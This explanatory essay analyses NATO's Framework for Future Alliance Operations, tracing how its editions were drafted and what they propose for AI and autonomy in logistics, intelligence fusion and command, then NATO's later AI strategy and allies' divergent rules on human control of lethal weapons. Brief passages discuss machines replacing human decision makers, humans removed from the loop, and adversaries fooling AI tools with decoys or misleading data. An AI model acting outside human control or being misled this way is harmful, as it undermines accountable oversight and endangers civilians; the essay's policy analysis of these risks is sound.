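# NATO's Framework for Future Alliance Operations and what it says about AI

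## What is the Framework, and what weight does it carry in NATO planning?

The Framework for Future Alliance Operations (FFAO) is a public report in which the two top military commanders of the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO) advise its members on the forces they will need about fifteen years ahead. The first edition came out in 2015. General Curtis Scaparrotti of the US Army and General Denis Mercier of the French Air Force signed the second, NATO's *Framework for Future Alliance Operations* (2018). Scaparrotti led Allied Command Operations (ACO), the headquarters in Belgium that runs the Alliance's current operations. Mercier led Allied Command Transformation (ACT) in Norfolk, Virginia, which prepares forces for the future and led the writing of the Framework. ACT's commander stressed in remarks published by NATO (2017) that the two headquarters take turns supporting each other.

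The commanders wrote the Framework mainly for decision makers, defence planners and staff in NATO and its member and partner nations. They also released it openly, hoping that academics, companies and the public would argue with it.

The work began as an attempt to fix a gap in NATO's defence planning. The Alliance owns few forces and depends on what its members build and buy, so every four years it runs the NATO Defence Planning Process (NDPP). Member governments first agree on Political Guidance, which sets how many operations, and of what size, NATO should be able to carry out. Planners work out the capabilities these operations require, divide them among the members as targets, and later check progress. In NATO's *Future Framework for Alliance Operations Workshop #1* (2013), a briefing paper for a meeting in Copenhagen, ACT complained that until recently the process had lacked any lasting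 method of examining the long-term future. In September 2014, Mercier's predecessor, General Jean-Paul Paloméros, pressed the same point on the Military Committee, where the members' chiefs of defence sit. In a speech that ACT reprinted in NATO's *Military Implications Workshop* (2014), he said that a new planning cycle was about to start and that the commanders had to state their advice clearly before it did.

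ACT's remedy was a programme called Long-Term Military Transformation, which produces two reports in sequence. The Strategic Foresight Analysis (SFA) describes global trends, and the Framework draws military conclusions from them.

### From world trends to military abilities

The 2018 edition starts from the twenty trends in the 2017 Strategic Foresight Analysis, which Allied Command Transformation sorted under politics, society, technology, economics and the environment. The trends include ageing populations, the growth of cities and commercial firms' lead over governments in new technology.

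ACT derived Instability Situations from these trends. These are generic future events serious enough that the Alliance might respond with military force, and they include events as different as conventional war and pandemic disease. Several could occur at once and make each other worse, which the commanders call hyper-instability.

The next step asks what forces need to be in order to cope. NATO's 2018 edition gives the answer as five Strategic Military Perspectives, a clumsy name for five qualities:

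- **Credible:** friends and adversaries believe that the forces can deter and defend.
- **Networked:** the forces draw on the abilities of allies, partners and outside bodies.
- **Aware:** leaders share an understanding of the situation early enough to decide well.
- **Agile:** the forces respond to changing problems in time.
- **Resilient:** they endure setbacks and recover quickly.

The Military Implications come last and state what forces need to be able to do, in seven main ability areas. Prepare covers training, readiness and procurement. Project covers moving troops over long distances, Engage covers fighting, and Sustain covers supply, engineering and medicine. Protect covers defence against threats, and Inform covers gathering intelligence. Consult, Command and Control (C3) covers how allies confer and how commanders direct their forces. ACT used the headings that NATO's defence planners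 already used to sort capabilities, so it is clear where an ability in the Framework belongs in their process.

The growth of cities shows how the steps fit together. The SFA records it as a trend and warns that NATO may have to operate in urban areas. The Instability Situations include large-scale violence against civilians, especially in cities. In the third step, Awareness includes understanding local cultures. Under Engage, forces need to strike accurately in megacities with minimal collateral damage.

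Most of the abilities are listed without the situation or quality behind them, however, so readers have to put that trail together themselves. The first edition had the same weakness. Participants in a 2016 review in Lucerne, Switzerland, found the links between its perspectives and its implications unclear, according to NATO's *Strategic Foresight Analysis (SFA) Workshop Report* (2016), which also covers the Framework. A year later, at a workshop in Rome, some participants suggested writing the chapter on abilities before the chapter on qualities. That order would make little sense if the abilities were derived from the qualities, so the sequence is better read as a way of organising military judgement.

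ACT's earlier working papers describe another stage, a June 2014 workshop in Amsterdam where 68 people worked through the Instability Situations for the first edition. NATO's *Preliminary report FFAO workshop Amsterdam* (2014) condensed their output into eleven "common challenges" that applied across the situations, such as states that hide behind proxies and events that move faster than NATO can decide. ACT then drafted the perspectives from these challenges and sent them to ACO for comment.

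### What changed between the editions

NATO (2016) summarised the first edition in a briefing paper for the Lucerne meeting. The table sets that summary beside the second edition.

| | 2015 edition | 2018 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon | 2030 | 2035 and beyond |
| Instability Situations | Ten: challenged access to the global commons; conflict in the Euro-Atlantic region; disruptive migration; high-impact cyber threat; large-scale disaster; megacity turmoil; non-state actors that rival states; disruption of space capability; state-on-state conflict; weapons of mass destruction | Fifteen: weapons of mass destruction; conventional war; threat escalation; hybrid war; irregular war; terrorism; disruption of the global commons; attack on critical infrastructure; information warfare; cyberattack; governance challenges; endangerment of civilians; mass migration; pandemic disease; natural or man-made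 disaster |
| Strategic Military Perspectives | Operational agility; security networking; shared resilience; strategic awareness; strategic communications | Credible; networked; aware; agile; resilient |

(The global commons are areas outside any one nation's jurisdiction, such as the high seas and space.)

ACT chose 2035 because it lies beyond current procurement plans but is close enough for conclusions to remain plausible. The list of situations has five more entries than in the first edition, but much of the change comes from dividing them more finely. Conventional war, hybrid war and threat escalation now have separate entries, as does pandemic disease, which the first edition put under large-scale disaster. Space and megacities no longer have their own entries. Interference with satellites is now under the global commons, and urban violence is under the endangerment of civilians. A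 draft that NATO (2016) circulated before the second workshop had thirteen situations, including an "Artificial Intelligence Society" that has no entry in the final fifteen.

The perspectives had also changed before the first edition appeared. A November 2014 draft had six. ACT dropped Adaptive Shaping, which meant influencing the security environment in advance, and Military Operational Guidance, which meant settling authorisations and limits before a crisis. It made strategic communications, then part of Adaptive Shaping, a separate perspective.

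In the second edition, ACT also added a discussion of how war changes and how it stays the same, a set of legal and ethical questions, and a section on opportunities. It condensed the five qualities into a "Central Idea" and named some conditions of success that soldiers do not control, such as public support and adequate budgets. A new scheme divides operations into prevention, intervention, stabilisation and transition. Annexes cover cities, Alliance cohesion and technology, and the technology annex includes material from NATO's research network, the Science and Technology Organization (STO). The commanders gave new emphasis to nuclear issues, terrorism, cyberspace, space and disruptive technologies, and described artificial intelligence as a "game-changer".

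### Four workshops and a line-by-line review

ACT based the 2018 edition on group discussions at four workshops: Lucerne in April 2016, to find gaps in the first edition; Bydgoszcz, Poland, in September 2016, on the security environment; Rome in March 2017, on the qualities of forces; and Stavanger, Norway, in October 2017, on their abilities. On average, about a hundred specialists attended each workshop. They came from NATO commands, member and partner nations, the European Union, universities, think tanks, companies, and NATO's Centres of Excellence, which specialise in subjects such as cyber defence or military medicine.

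NATO's *Framework for Future Alliance Operations (FFAO) Rome Workshop Report* (2017) describes the procedure. Participants answered a survey beforehand. Eight groups then tested ACT's draft against imagined events, including a pandemic, a cyberattack and a conventional war, while a "red team" challenged their thinking. ACT had proposed that future forces should be "federated", but few participants agreed on what the word meant. One group thought it interchangeable with "networked", the word the commanders eventually used. Another group objected that "credible" was neither tangible nor measurable and asked for "ready" instead, but "credible" stayed.

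In Stavanger, the groups drafted lists of abilities under the seven headings, and some of their lines went into the published edition nearly unchanged. For instance, the need to repair ports and airfields rapidly appears in almost the same words in NATO's *Report from the FFAO Workshop, Stavanger, Norway* (2017) and in the final text. ACT also sent each chapter to representatives of all the member nations and ran an independent test of the document within its own command. The two Strategic Commands then reviewed the document line by line before the generals signed it.

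A process like this is good at catching omissions. In Lucerne, a group of 22 produced more than 138 recommendations on the abilities chapter alone. They pointed out that the first edition avoided nuclear deterrence, did not consider what happens after a conflict, and had dropped political consultation from its section on command. NATO's 2018 edition deals with all three and includes a glossary, which the participants had also requested.

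Group discussion cannot show how likely any of the fifteen situations is, and the commanders attach no probabilities to them. It also does not test the SFA, which ACT's team assumed was a valid indicator of the future, so a mistake in the SFA's trends could carry over into the abilities.

Total attendance at Lucerne, Rome and Stavanger was 301. ACT accounted for 69 of these and ACO, the command that would have to fight with the forces under discussion, for only 7. NATO recorded that the Lucerne group reviewing the abilities chapter had asked for more people from ACO, but three attended in Rome and three in Stavanger. ACO gave its views in the final review, but by then the structure and most of the ideas were in place.

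Review by every member probably also removed signs of disagreement from the text. According to an article in Ethik und Militär (2018), a journal on military ethics, the 2017 SFA records differing opinions where the 29 allies could not agree. The Framework seldom does this, though in a footnote the commanders acknowledge that members disagree about whether space is a separate domain of warfare. Elsewhere, it is hard to tell whether members firmly agreed with a sentence or just did not object to it.

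### Formal standing

The two Strategic Commands approved the Framework's first edition on 21 August 2015. In October the Military Committee acknowledged that the Framework was useful for defence planning. According to NATO's report the following spring, the Committee concluded that planners should consider the Framework as they extended their process into the long term. It also told ACT to finish later editions in time for the following planning cycles. On 20 November 2015 the North Atlantic Council, NATO's highest political body, noted this advice. Noting advice means formally acknowledging it, which falls well short of adopting it.

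The 2018 edition gives a slightly weaker version of the Committee's conclusion, that the Framework "can be used" to inform defence planning. ACT's own descriptions had also varied. Its briefing paper for Lucerne called the Framework "direction and guidance" in one paragraph and "best military advice" in another. By 2018 the commanders had settled on calling it advice, and they stated that it is "neither an intelligence estimate, nor an approved NATO policy". They strongly recommend the Military Implications, but these are not requirements or a list of capabilities that members must supply. The commanders also do not rank anything by importance, because priorities are set in a classified part of the planning process.

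The Framework can, however, influence that process. NATO intended the 2018 edition to help shape the Military Committee's contribution to the 2019 Political Guidance, and then to inform every step of the planning cycle that followed. For an idea in the Framework to affect planning targets, the Committee had to accept it, then the governments that agree the guidance, and then the planners who turn the guidance into targets. Each group could leave an idea out without having to reject it.

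The Framework also influenced planning in less formal ways. Of the 22 people in the Lucerne group on abilities, 11 had already used the first edition in their own country's defence planning, and 5 had used it in jobs at NATO headquarters or the Centres of Excellence. These people were willing to spend two days discussing the Framework, so their answers are weak evidence of how defence ministries in general use it. A dispute in Rome is better evidence. ACT proposed replacing the awkward term "Strategic Military Perspectives" but kept it after several groups objected, one of them because national documents already referred to the 2015 edition.

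## What do the two editions want AI and autonomous systems to do?

In its working papers for the 2015 edition, ACT mentioned AI mainly as something NATO's opponents would have. NATO's *Strategic Military Perspectives Workshop Read-Ahead* (2014), the briefing for the June workshop in Amsterdam, describes the ten Instability Situations. In the one on cyber threats, hostile groups use "robotic and artificially intelligent systems" to degrade the Alliance's command networks. In the one on war between states, AI and robots are among the advanced technologies that states in general possess by 2030. The briefing does not propose that NATO itself use AI, partly because ACT wrote these pages to describe problems.

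By November, ACT had drafted the chapter on the qualities that forces need, and it printed the draft in NATO's *Military Implications Workshop Read-Ahead* (2014). Autonomous systems come up once, in paragraph 5-3, where ACT suggests that forces could respond faster by quickly adopting them and merging them with existing equipment. An annex lists unmanned systems among the technologies whose spread would shrink NATO's technological lead. AI and robotics do not appear. ACT expected that monitoring finance, energy, water and cyberspace would produce large amounts of data, and it wanted to recognise anomalies early. It looked to unnamed "new and emerging technologies" for the analysis, and later proposed AI for this work.

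The published 2015 edition may have gone further than this draft, since ACT had not yet written the chapter on abilities, where particular technologies are more likely to come up. Two signs suggest it did not go very far. Specialists who reviewed that chapter in Lucerne in 2016 asked for a section on emerging technologies under every heading, according to NATO's workshop report. In the 2018 edition, the commanders listed AI among the subjects they were newly emphasizing.

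### How AI entered the 2018 edition

At Lucerne, AI first came up as a danger to society. One group proposed an Instability Situation called "Artificial Intelligence Society", in which people welcome AI and then turn against it, unemployment follows, and the scenario ends in "superseded governments". The group offered this as a raw idea for further work. It did not explain why such a crisis might call for military force, which may be why the entry was dropped.

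The same participants worried that autonomous systems could deliver weapons of mass destruction. They also thought such systems could challenge the defences an adversary uses to keep other forces out of a region. Another group wanted more help from scientists. The Framework would describe long-term military problems, and scientists would reply with the opportunities technology might create. NATO recorded the STO's growing involvement as a positive development.

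NATO's *FFAO Workshop Read-Ahead Material*, the briefing for the Stavanger workshop, contains a working draft dated 25 July 2017. The draft's chapter on the security environment already described AI as a technology that speeds up change and raises ethical questions. But the paragraphs on preparing, moving and fighting still mentioned autonomous systems and robots, but not AI. The table compares three of these paragraphs with the published text.

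| Subject | Draft of July 2017 | Published text of March 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| What leaders should learn about | Autonomous and robotic machines, big data, cyberspace, space | Autonomy, robotics, AI, advanced data analytics, cyberspace, space |
| What experiments should cover | Autonomous systems; cyber, hybrid and space warfare | The same subjects, plus AI and human augmentation |
| Autonomous systems in combat | NATO should exploit them as a "force multiplier" | Forces should exploit remotely controlled, automated and "potentially" autonomous systems |

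In the first two rows, the published edition adds AI to existing lists. This suggests that AI was added late to a set of abilities worked out without it. The published edition is also more cautious about weapons. The July edition argued that unmanned systems and swarms, which are large groups of machines acting together, would let NATO mass its forces while reducing costs and the risk to life. The published edition omits this argument and mentions swarms only as a threat.

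The Stavanger workshop is the most likely source of the additions, because it took place between the two versions and its second day opened with a session on the STO's technology trends. But member nations and ACO also reviewed the text after the workshop, and either could have asked for the softer wording on weapons.

### Two definitions and twelve technologies

The 2018 edition defines AI twice. Annex B, on technology, defines it as "the ability of machines to match humans" in learning, reasoning, planning and acting in complex settings that combine computers with physical equipment. The glossary uses Merriam-Webster's definition, which covers both a branch of computer science and the capability of a machine to "imitate intelligent human behavior".

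Annex B's standard for AI, matching people, is much harder to meet than the glossary's, which is imitating them. In 2018, software could already translate text and recognise objects in photographs, which is enough to meet the glossary's definition, but no machine could match a person at learning, reasoning, planning and acting together. A planner who followed Annex B would therefore have to wait for research to succeed, while one who followed the glossary could buy existing software. The examples in Annex B do not settle which kind of AI is meant. Replacing human decision makers might well require a machine that matches people, but detecting anomalies in data does not.

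The glossary also has an entry for "advanced data analytics", taken from the research firm Gartner, that includes machine learning and neural networks. These were the main methods of AI at the time, yet the commanders list AI and advanced data analytics as if they were different tools. Counting the mentions of AI therefore understates how much of it they proposed. There is no definition of an autonomous system, and the word "autonomous" has more than one meaning in the text. In paragraph 84, a "logistically autonomous" unit is one that can operate without a steady flow of supplies.

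Annex B takes its main list of technologies from the STO, a network of nearly 5,000 scientists, engineers and analysts. At the request of NATO's Science and Technology Board, STO panels had been writing Technology Watch Cards, each of which assessed how mature a technology was and how it might affect the Alliance's capabilities. A review of the cards as of December 2016 produced twelve areas that could be game-changing:

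- additive manufacturing, or 3D printing
- computing that is available everywhere
- predictive analytics
- social media
- unmanned air vehicles
- advanced materials
- mixed reality, which blends real and virtual surroundings
- sensors everywhere
- artificial intelligence
- control of the electromagnetic spectrum
- hypersonic vehicles, which travel at more than five times the speed of sound
- soldier systems, such as powered exoskeletons

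The commanders call AI a game-changer in their summary, but the annex describes eleven other areas the same way, including social media. The annex does not rank them. It also omits the assessments of each technology's maturity, so readers cannot tell whether the STO expected useful AI before or after hypersonic missiles. The STO had included only technologies within its remit that suited international research. To fill some of the gaps, the annex adds four subjects from a US Army survey: energy, smart cities, food and water, and space.

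Annex B also suggests using AI to control vehicles and robots, fuse information, conduct psychological operations and tutor people. The chapter on abilities has no counterpart to the uses in psychological operations and tutoring, even though Engage includes influencing opinion and Prepare is largely about training. ACT does not seem to have worked through the annex systematically when drafting that chapter.

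### Uses in each ability area

The 2018 edition has 51 paragraphs on abilities, of which 11 mention AI. Two of these concern command, where AI would help leaders understand problems and decide quickly. The other nine are in Prepare, Sustain, Inform and Protect.

Sustain has the widest range of uses. The commanders want small, scattered units that need little outside supply, and suggest that autonomous systems, AI and 3D printing could make this possible (paragraph 84). Paragraph 85 adds automated monitoring of equipment through a "digital twin", a virtual copy that tracks the real machine's condition, and describes autonomous repair as a potential game-changer. Driverless vehicles and autonomous delivery could move supplies around the area of operations (paragraph 87). The medical proposals in paragraph 88 include automated surgery, critical-care teams of people and machines, and AI as one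 of several ways to improve the evacuation and treatment of casualties.

Most of the supply proposals are meant to shrink the depots and convoys that an army needs. One reason, given in the annex on cities, is that known concentrations of forces are vulnerable. In paragraph 86, the commanders want AI and similar tools to remove unnecessary redundancy from supply, but they also want backup systems where necessary. These aims conflict because it is hard to know in advance which spare parts are unnecessary, and software that learned from peacetime demand could badly underestimate what a war uses up. The November 2014 draft had instead advised seeking redundancy "wherever possible".

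In Prepare, AI is mostly something for people to study. Paragraph 63 covers educating leaders, and in paragraph 65 the commanders want experiments with AI and autonomous systems, and near real-time analysis of NATO's own operations. The one direct use is in recruitment, where the second of two paragraphs numbered 62 says that demographic change will make recruits harder to find and that automation and AI "may offer new solutions". The commanders do not explain whether they mean software that finds suitable recruits or machines that do the work of missing ones. The two would affect the size of a force very differently.

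Engage does not mention AI. Its only direct reference to autonomy is in paragraph 80, which lists remotely controlled, automated and "potentially" autonomous systems. The order suggests decreasing human involvement, from a machine that a person steers to one that chooses its own actions, and only the last is qualified. Paragraph 78 creates more pressure for autonomy, because the commanders want extremely precise weapons that work at long range and when communications are poor. A weapon that loses contact with its operator has to finish the attack on its own, follow preset instructions, or abort. The commanders do not discuss this choice under Engage.

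Paragraphs 68 to 72, on Project, give AI and autonomous systems no role. This looks like an oversight, because moving an army across an ocean takes a lot of planning, and Annex B lists automated logistics planning as a use of widespread sensors.

In Protect, AI appears only as a threat. Paragraph 98 lists it with autonomous systems, swarms, quantum computing and many other technologies that could "revolutionise warfare". The commanders worry mainly that hostile groups can adopt such technologies without paying for the research. They want forces to monitor the threats and develop protective measures, but they do not describe what an attack with AI would look like. The annex on cities is a little clearer. It warns that separating people from their weapons will let adversaries disrupt or control larger urban areas with smaller forces. The commanders do not propose using AI for defence either.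 Paragraph 95 calls for the ability to detect and investigate every form of cyberattack, but the document does not connect this to the anomaly detection in Annex B, which would suit the task.

### One example from start to finish

AI has its clearest role in Inform, and that role can be traced back to a world trend, the growth of global networks (trend 12 in the summary of the 2017 SFA). More sensors and data give NATO opportunities but also create vulnerabilities, and adversaries can use the same networks to spread false information. The commanders apply this trend to future conflict, where they expect more sensors and more everyday objects connected to the internet.

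The Instability Situation is a hybrid war, in which a hostile state mixes military and other means while avoiding responsibility for them. The commanders give no example, but one might be a week in which a cargo ship damages an undersea cable, a cyberattack closes a port, and rumours of food shortages spread on social media. Each event could be an accident or an ordinary crime. A coastguard, a port company and the police might each hold one piece of the evidence and have little reason to suspect a foreign government.

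The Framework for Future Alliance Operations calls for forces to be aware. Paragraph 43 singles out hybrid warfare as a reason for the Alliance to gain broad knowledge and identify the first signs of a threat. Paragraph 44 describes data as a strategic resource and the fusion of information as vital.

The abilities then follow the order in which intelligence staff work:

1. **Collect:** automated processes gather data from many sources, including connected objects and cheap autonomous devices that NATO can afford to lose (paragraph 107).
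2. **Process:** staff convert the data into a usable form and combine it, with AI and other tools increasing the speed (paragraph 108).
3. **Distribute:** the results go to the people who need them, in a form that suits each user (paragraph 109).
4. **Warn:** allies use AI and data analytics on a shared store of information, so that warning systems recognise the early phases of a crisis (paragraph 110).

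In the imagined case, software would place the ship's track, the port's network records and the rumours on one timeline and alert an analyst that they might be connected. The Alliance could then act days earlier than if each agency had worked alone.

The data is the weak point. An adversary who knows that NATO is watching social media can fill it with misleading posts, and a system that combines false reports with true ones may produce a wrong picture faster than people would. In paragraph 95 the commanders want NATO to validate its information and protect it from manipulation, but they do not apply this to AI. Much of the evidence would also belong to companies and national agencies. The commanders acknowledge in paragraph 107 that NATO may need new agreements and legal frameworks, though for new technology in general. Even a correct warning might not lead to action. According to the November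 2014 draft, adversaries would use "calculated ambiguity" to avoid being identified, and unconventional attacks to make agreement among allies harder. AI could help governments that hesitate because they lack evidence, but some hesitate because they fear the consequences of naming the culprit.

### Proposals without numbers

None of the proposals on AI has a quantity, a cost or a date other than the horizon of 2035 and beyond. In paragraph 108, forces should "increase the rate at which they process information", but the paragraph gives no current rate, so nobody could later establish whether they had succeeded. It is also often unclear who should act. The Lucerne reviewers had complained that they could not always tell whether an ability belonged to a member nation or to a NATO force. The problem remains in Inform, where NATO should invest in automated collection but "forces" should process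 the results.

Some of this vagueness is deliberate, because the Military Implications are advice and planners decide on quantities later. Exact numbers of robots would not have made a forecast for 2035 more credible. But the proposals also differ in how much they explain about the task. Paragraph 86 lists AI with 3D printing, blockchain and digital twins as technologies that might streamline supply, and removing AI from the list would barely change the request. The proposal to fuse intelligence is better because it identifies the input, the work and the product, so a planner could turn it into a requirement by adding figures.

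The most specific requests are in the annex on cities, which recommends that planners consider "Persistent Autonomous Sustainment from the Air" and autonomous air surveillance when they set the minimum capabilities the Alliance requires. The annex doesn't specify a payload, range or number of aircraft, but a planner would know what kind of machine to look for and at which step of the NDPP to raise it.

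## How much decision-making does the Framework leave to machines?

The 2018 Framework for Future Alliance Operations makes the case for AI in command in paragraphs 99 to 102, under Consult, Command and Control (C3). It starts from the OODA loop, the cycle in which each side in a conflict observes, orients itself, decides and acts. It says forces should speed up this cycle at every level of command to "out-pace the adversary".

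The Framework expects future operations to involve more data than staffs can handle unaided. It says that AI and similar tools can analyse the data faster, that this lets leaders decide sooner, and that the side that decides sooner gains the advantage. It does not explain why deciding sooner helps, but one of its examples in paragraph 101 illustrates the reason. The example is time-sensitive targeting, which means attacking something that will soon move. Suppose a missile launcher stops for twenty minutes. A headquarters that takes half an hour to find it, check what it is and approve a strike will strike after it has left, while one that takes ten minutes can destroy it.

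The commanders also want AI and other tools to help staffs with slower work, such as understanding complex problems, comparing courses of action, assessing risks, running war games and sending concise advice to political leaders.

In these paragraphs, AI assists leaders and does not replace them. The commanders write that command will remain both an art and a science. Technology will strengthen the science, but the art "will remain the main challenge", so nations should invest in people and develop innovative leaders. AI is only one way to act quickly. Under mission command, a commander states the aim and lets subordinates choose how to achieve it, which saves time because they do not have to wait for detailed orders. In paragraph 112, the commanders credit mission command and better awareness with letting NATO outpace its adversaries' decisions. They expect new technologies to drive most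 changes but do not name AI in that paragraph.

However, software that assists with a decision can come close to making it. Paragraph 101 calls for producing target lists fast enough for commanders to attack quickly. If software drafts the list, it largely determines which targets the commander considers. An officer with two minutes to review fifty entries may approve whatever the software listed. The Framework does not specify how much time a person should get for this review, or whether anyone must approve each attack.

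### Forecasts of decisions without people

Two other passages go further. Annex B lists "replacement of human decision makers" as a potential impact of AI. In paragraph 25, the commanders write that future conflict may include operations "in which humans are not directly involved in the decision cycle".

The phrase "not directly involved" in paragraph 25 could mean either that people can only abort a machine's action or that they have no control over it. *NATO Must Embrace AI and Autonomous Weapons*, from the Washington think tank CEPA, describes the first as having a person on the loop and the second as having people off the loop. It distinguishes both from a third degree of autonomy, with a person in the loop, where people have a great deal of control.

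The passages are forecasts, so they do not strictly contradict the advice on command. The Framework can predict that machines will replace some decision makers and still advise NATO to develop better leaders. Paragraph 25 covers everyone who might fight, including NATO's enemies, and the commanders introduce its list with "may". Annex B gives generic examples of what technologies could do, with a warning that they could put NATO at a disadvantage as well as an advantage.

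The Framework's forecast is hard to reconcile with its advice. If an adversary takes people out of its decision cycle, and NATO must be faster than that adversary, NATO's own leaders become the slowest part of its system. The Framework does not say whether NATO should then accept being slower or remove people too.

Part of the forecast has already come true. *The Alliance Has No Common Answer To A Machine-Speed Question* (Oktenli, 2026) describes attacks during and after the 2020 Nagorno-Karabakh war that combined munitions which choose their own targets with follow-up strikes confirmed by a person. European forces have been more cautious. Laura Bruun, who studies military AI at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, told Euronews (2026) that a person always makes the final decision in semi-autonomous weapons.

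### The questions in paragraph 27

The commanders knew that they had left the matter open. In paragraph 27 they list questions that NATO should discuss "today so that forces are prepared for future challenges". Four concern machine decisions:

- How should forces use AI and autonomous systems, including lethal ones?
- What level of autonomous decision-making is NATO willing to accept?
- How should NATO deal with adversaries that use lethal autonomous systems?
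- Will data analytics provide legally acceptable targeting information?

All four depend on the law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, which limits how states may fight, whatever their reasons for fighting. The commanders list its principles in a footnote. Necessity allows only the force that a legitimate military purpose requires, and humanity forbids unnecessary suffering. Distinction requires attackers to tell military targets from civilians and to aim only at military targets. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage.

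The footnote omits precaution, the duty to do what is feasible to verify a target and spare civilians. The European Union treats precaution as fundamental alongside distinction and proportionality, as Gerald Mako explains in the Lieber Institute's *Unity in Principle, Variation in Practice* (2026).

Precaution is important to the question about data analytics. If software flags a man because his phone is often close to the phones of known fighters, he might be a fighter or the doctor who treats them. The law sets no percentage at which a statistical match makes him a lawful target, so the attacker has to find out what he does. Data analytics can provide evidence for that judgement but cannot replace it. Proportionality is harder still to leave to software, because the value of destroying a target depends on the commander's plan, and the number of civilians nearby can change within minutes.

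The law also requires NATO's members to spare civilians even when their enemy does not. They may shoot down an autonomous drone or attack its launch site, but they may not reply to an indiscriminate weapon with one of their own.

Governments disagree about how much human control the law requires. The commanders treat the level of autonomy as at least partly a political choice when they ask what NATO is "willing to accept".

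### Missing warnings about AI failure

The Framework raises the question of how much machines should decide, but barely considers that they might decide badly. Paragraph 101 calls for C3 systems to be reliable and secure, with automatic backup and recovery after damage. The annex on cities adds that forces should be able to fight "unplugged". These measures help when a system stops working, but they are much less useful when it keeps running and gives a wrong answer, because staff may see no reason to switch to the backup.

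The Framework also doesn't discuss the manipulation of AI models. The closest passage is paragraph 95, where the commanders want to protect "tools used in the decision-making process" from cyberattack. But an adversary can mislead an AI tool without breaking into it, for instance by building decoys that the tool misidentifies as tanks.

The Framework contains a few general warnings about technology. In the second paragraph numbered 62, the commanders mention overreliance on technology, but only as a risk of human augmentation. Annex A lists excessive expectations of technology among the consequences of a world trend, but none of the Framework's abilities addresses these expectations.

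The most serious omission is escalation, because the commanders recommend speed so strongly. In paragraph 26 they warn that threats and military exercises could provoke responses that lead to "strategic miscalculation", but they do not connect this danger to faster decisions. Two automated systems reacting to each other within seconds could turn an accident into an exchange of fire before either government knew about it.

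The commanders left details to planners, which explains some of these gaps. But they asked forces to identify the risks of human augmentation, and they could have asked them to do the same for AI.

### What NATO has answered since 2018

Three years later, NATO was still preparing for talks on artificial intelligence in weapons. In April 2021 David van Weel, the NATO official responsible for emerging security challenges, told C4ISRNET which issues would guide the talks, including whether an operator could turn off an autonomous vehicle that did something unexpected (*NATO tees up negotiations on artificial intelligence in weapons*, 2021).

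That October, defence ministers endorsed NATO's first AI strategy. In the public summary, NATO and its members commit themselves to six principles of responsible use:

- Lawfulness: they will follow national and international law, including humanitarian law and human rights law.
- Responsibility and accountability: they will use AI with "appropriate levels of judgment and care", and people will be clearly responsible for it.
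- Explainability and traceability: AI will be "appropriately understandable", with ways to review and verify it.
- Reliability: each application will have a well-defined use, and they will test its safety and security for that use throughout its life.
- Governability: people will be able to detect unintended consequences and disengage or deactivate a system that misbehaves.
- Bias mitigation: they will take steps to reduce unintended bias in applications and data.

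The principles closely reflect five that the US Defense Department adopted a year earlier, according to Breaking Defense's *NATO updates AI strategy for the age of ChatGPT* (2024).

The strategy's principle of governability addresses van Weel's question about the off switch. The strategy also fills two gaps in the Framework, on error and manipulation. To guard against error, NATO promises risk or impact assessments before it deploys AI. NATO also expects adversaries to exploit defects in allied AI systems, and recommends security audits to "stress-test" those systems. The summary does not discuss accidental escalation.

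The summary does not specify how much machines may decide. Making an officer clearly responsible for launching a weapon does not rule out the weapon then choosing its own target. Three of the six principles call for an "appropriate" degree of judgement, understanding, or interaction between people and machines, but the summary does not define "appropriate".

Ministers returned to the subject in October 2022 with an Autonomy Implementation Plan. NATO's summary of the plan extends the six principles to autonomous systems that use AI. On lethal autonomous weapons, NATO aligns itself with guiding principles that states agreed in 2019 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular types of weapon. Those principles affirm that humanitarian law applies fully to all weapons. NATO wants allies to manage "different levels of autonomy" together, but it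 sets no maximum level.

That same month, ministers created a Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board, which NATO (2022) called the focal point of its efforts to govern AI responsibly. The board first met in February 2023 and started work on a certification standard.

The revised strategy of July 2024 keeps the six principles and puts more weight on adoption and testing. NATO calls it "vital" to use generative AI, where applicable, as soon as possible. It also wants an Alliance-wide testing system to determine whether an application is safe and follows the principles. The strategy lists accountability when people and machines work together among the issues that "merit NATO's attention", which suggests that the 2021 principle had not settled it.

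NATO had published no newer AI strategy by the end of November 2026, and its *Innovation and technology* (2026) still presents the 2021 and 2024 documents as current. The most relevant later policy is the Rapid Adoption Action Plan of 2025, which aims to bring new technology into service within 24 months and encourages members to accept more risk in doing so. The public has seen only summaries of the strategies, so NATO may have set stricter limits in private.

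NATO members would find it hard to agree on a common limit because their policies differ. The table compares four of these policies, using accounts by the Lieber Institute and Oktenli.

| Member | Human role in lethal decisions | New treaty on autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | People must decide over life and death; the degree of control depends on the weapon and the situation | Wants a binding ban on weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law, and rules for the rest |
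| France | Would ban weapons wholly outside human control; accepts partial autonomy if people have sufficient control across the system's life | Supports the same approach, within the CCW |
| United Kingdom | Requires "context-appropriate" human involvement; says it has no fully autonomous weapons and will not develop them | Did not join the 39 states that declared themselves ready to negotiate in September 2025 |
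| United States | Permits autonomous weapons subject to "appropriate levels of human judgment" | Has declined to support negotiations on a binding treaty |

These differences matter most when allies fight together. Oktenli imagines allies sharing a network of sensors and weapons. One ally requires a person to authorise every attack, another lets machines attack inside a pre-approved area, and a third treats the same attack as routine self-defence. If the network strikes under the loosest rule, a cautious ally may learn afterwards that it took part in an attack its own rules forbid. The state that owned the weapon, the state that supplied the data and the commander who configured the network could each be held responsible, and nobody has settled in advance which would be.

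He proposes that each member declare its limit in machine-readable form and that shared systems apply the strictest one. This would protect cautious governments, but it would also let the most cautious member slow the others down, which the Framework aims to avoid.

The gap between American and European approaches to AI may be widening. *Europeanising NATO* (2026), published by the Estonian research centre ICDS, argues that the second Trump administration has put aside many of the concerns behind NATO's AI strategy to compete with China. Washington increasingly prioritises speed, while European governments focus on safety, transparency and accountability.

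### Does the faster side gain the advantage?

The argument from speed depends on quicker analysis leading to decisions at least as good as before. Ian Reynolds and Yasir Atalan doubt this in *Calibrating NATO's Vision of AI-Enabled Decision Support*, a commentary from CSIS, a Washington research institute. If allies' systems cannot share data properly, AI may quickly process old or irrelevant information. Models can also give biased answers or plausible but wrong ones, and acting sooner does not help a headquarters that has misread the situation.

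Reynolds and Atalan do not oppose AI in command. They recommend data sets designed for particular decisions, and leaders who know how models fail and are ready to use their own judgement. Their short commentary shows that AI does not guarantee better decisions, but it gives no error rates, so it does not show how often AI would make decisions worse.

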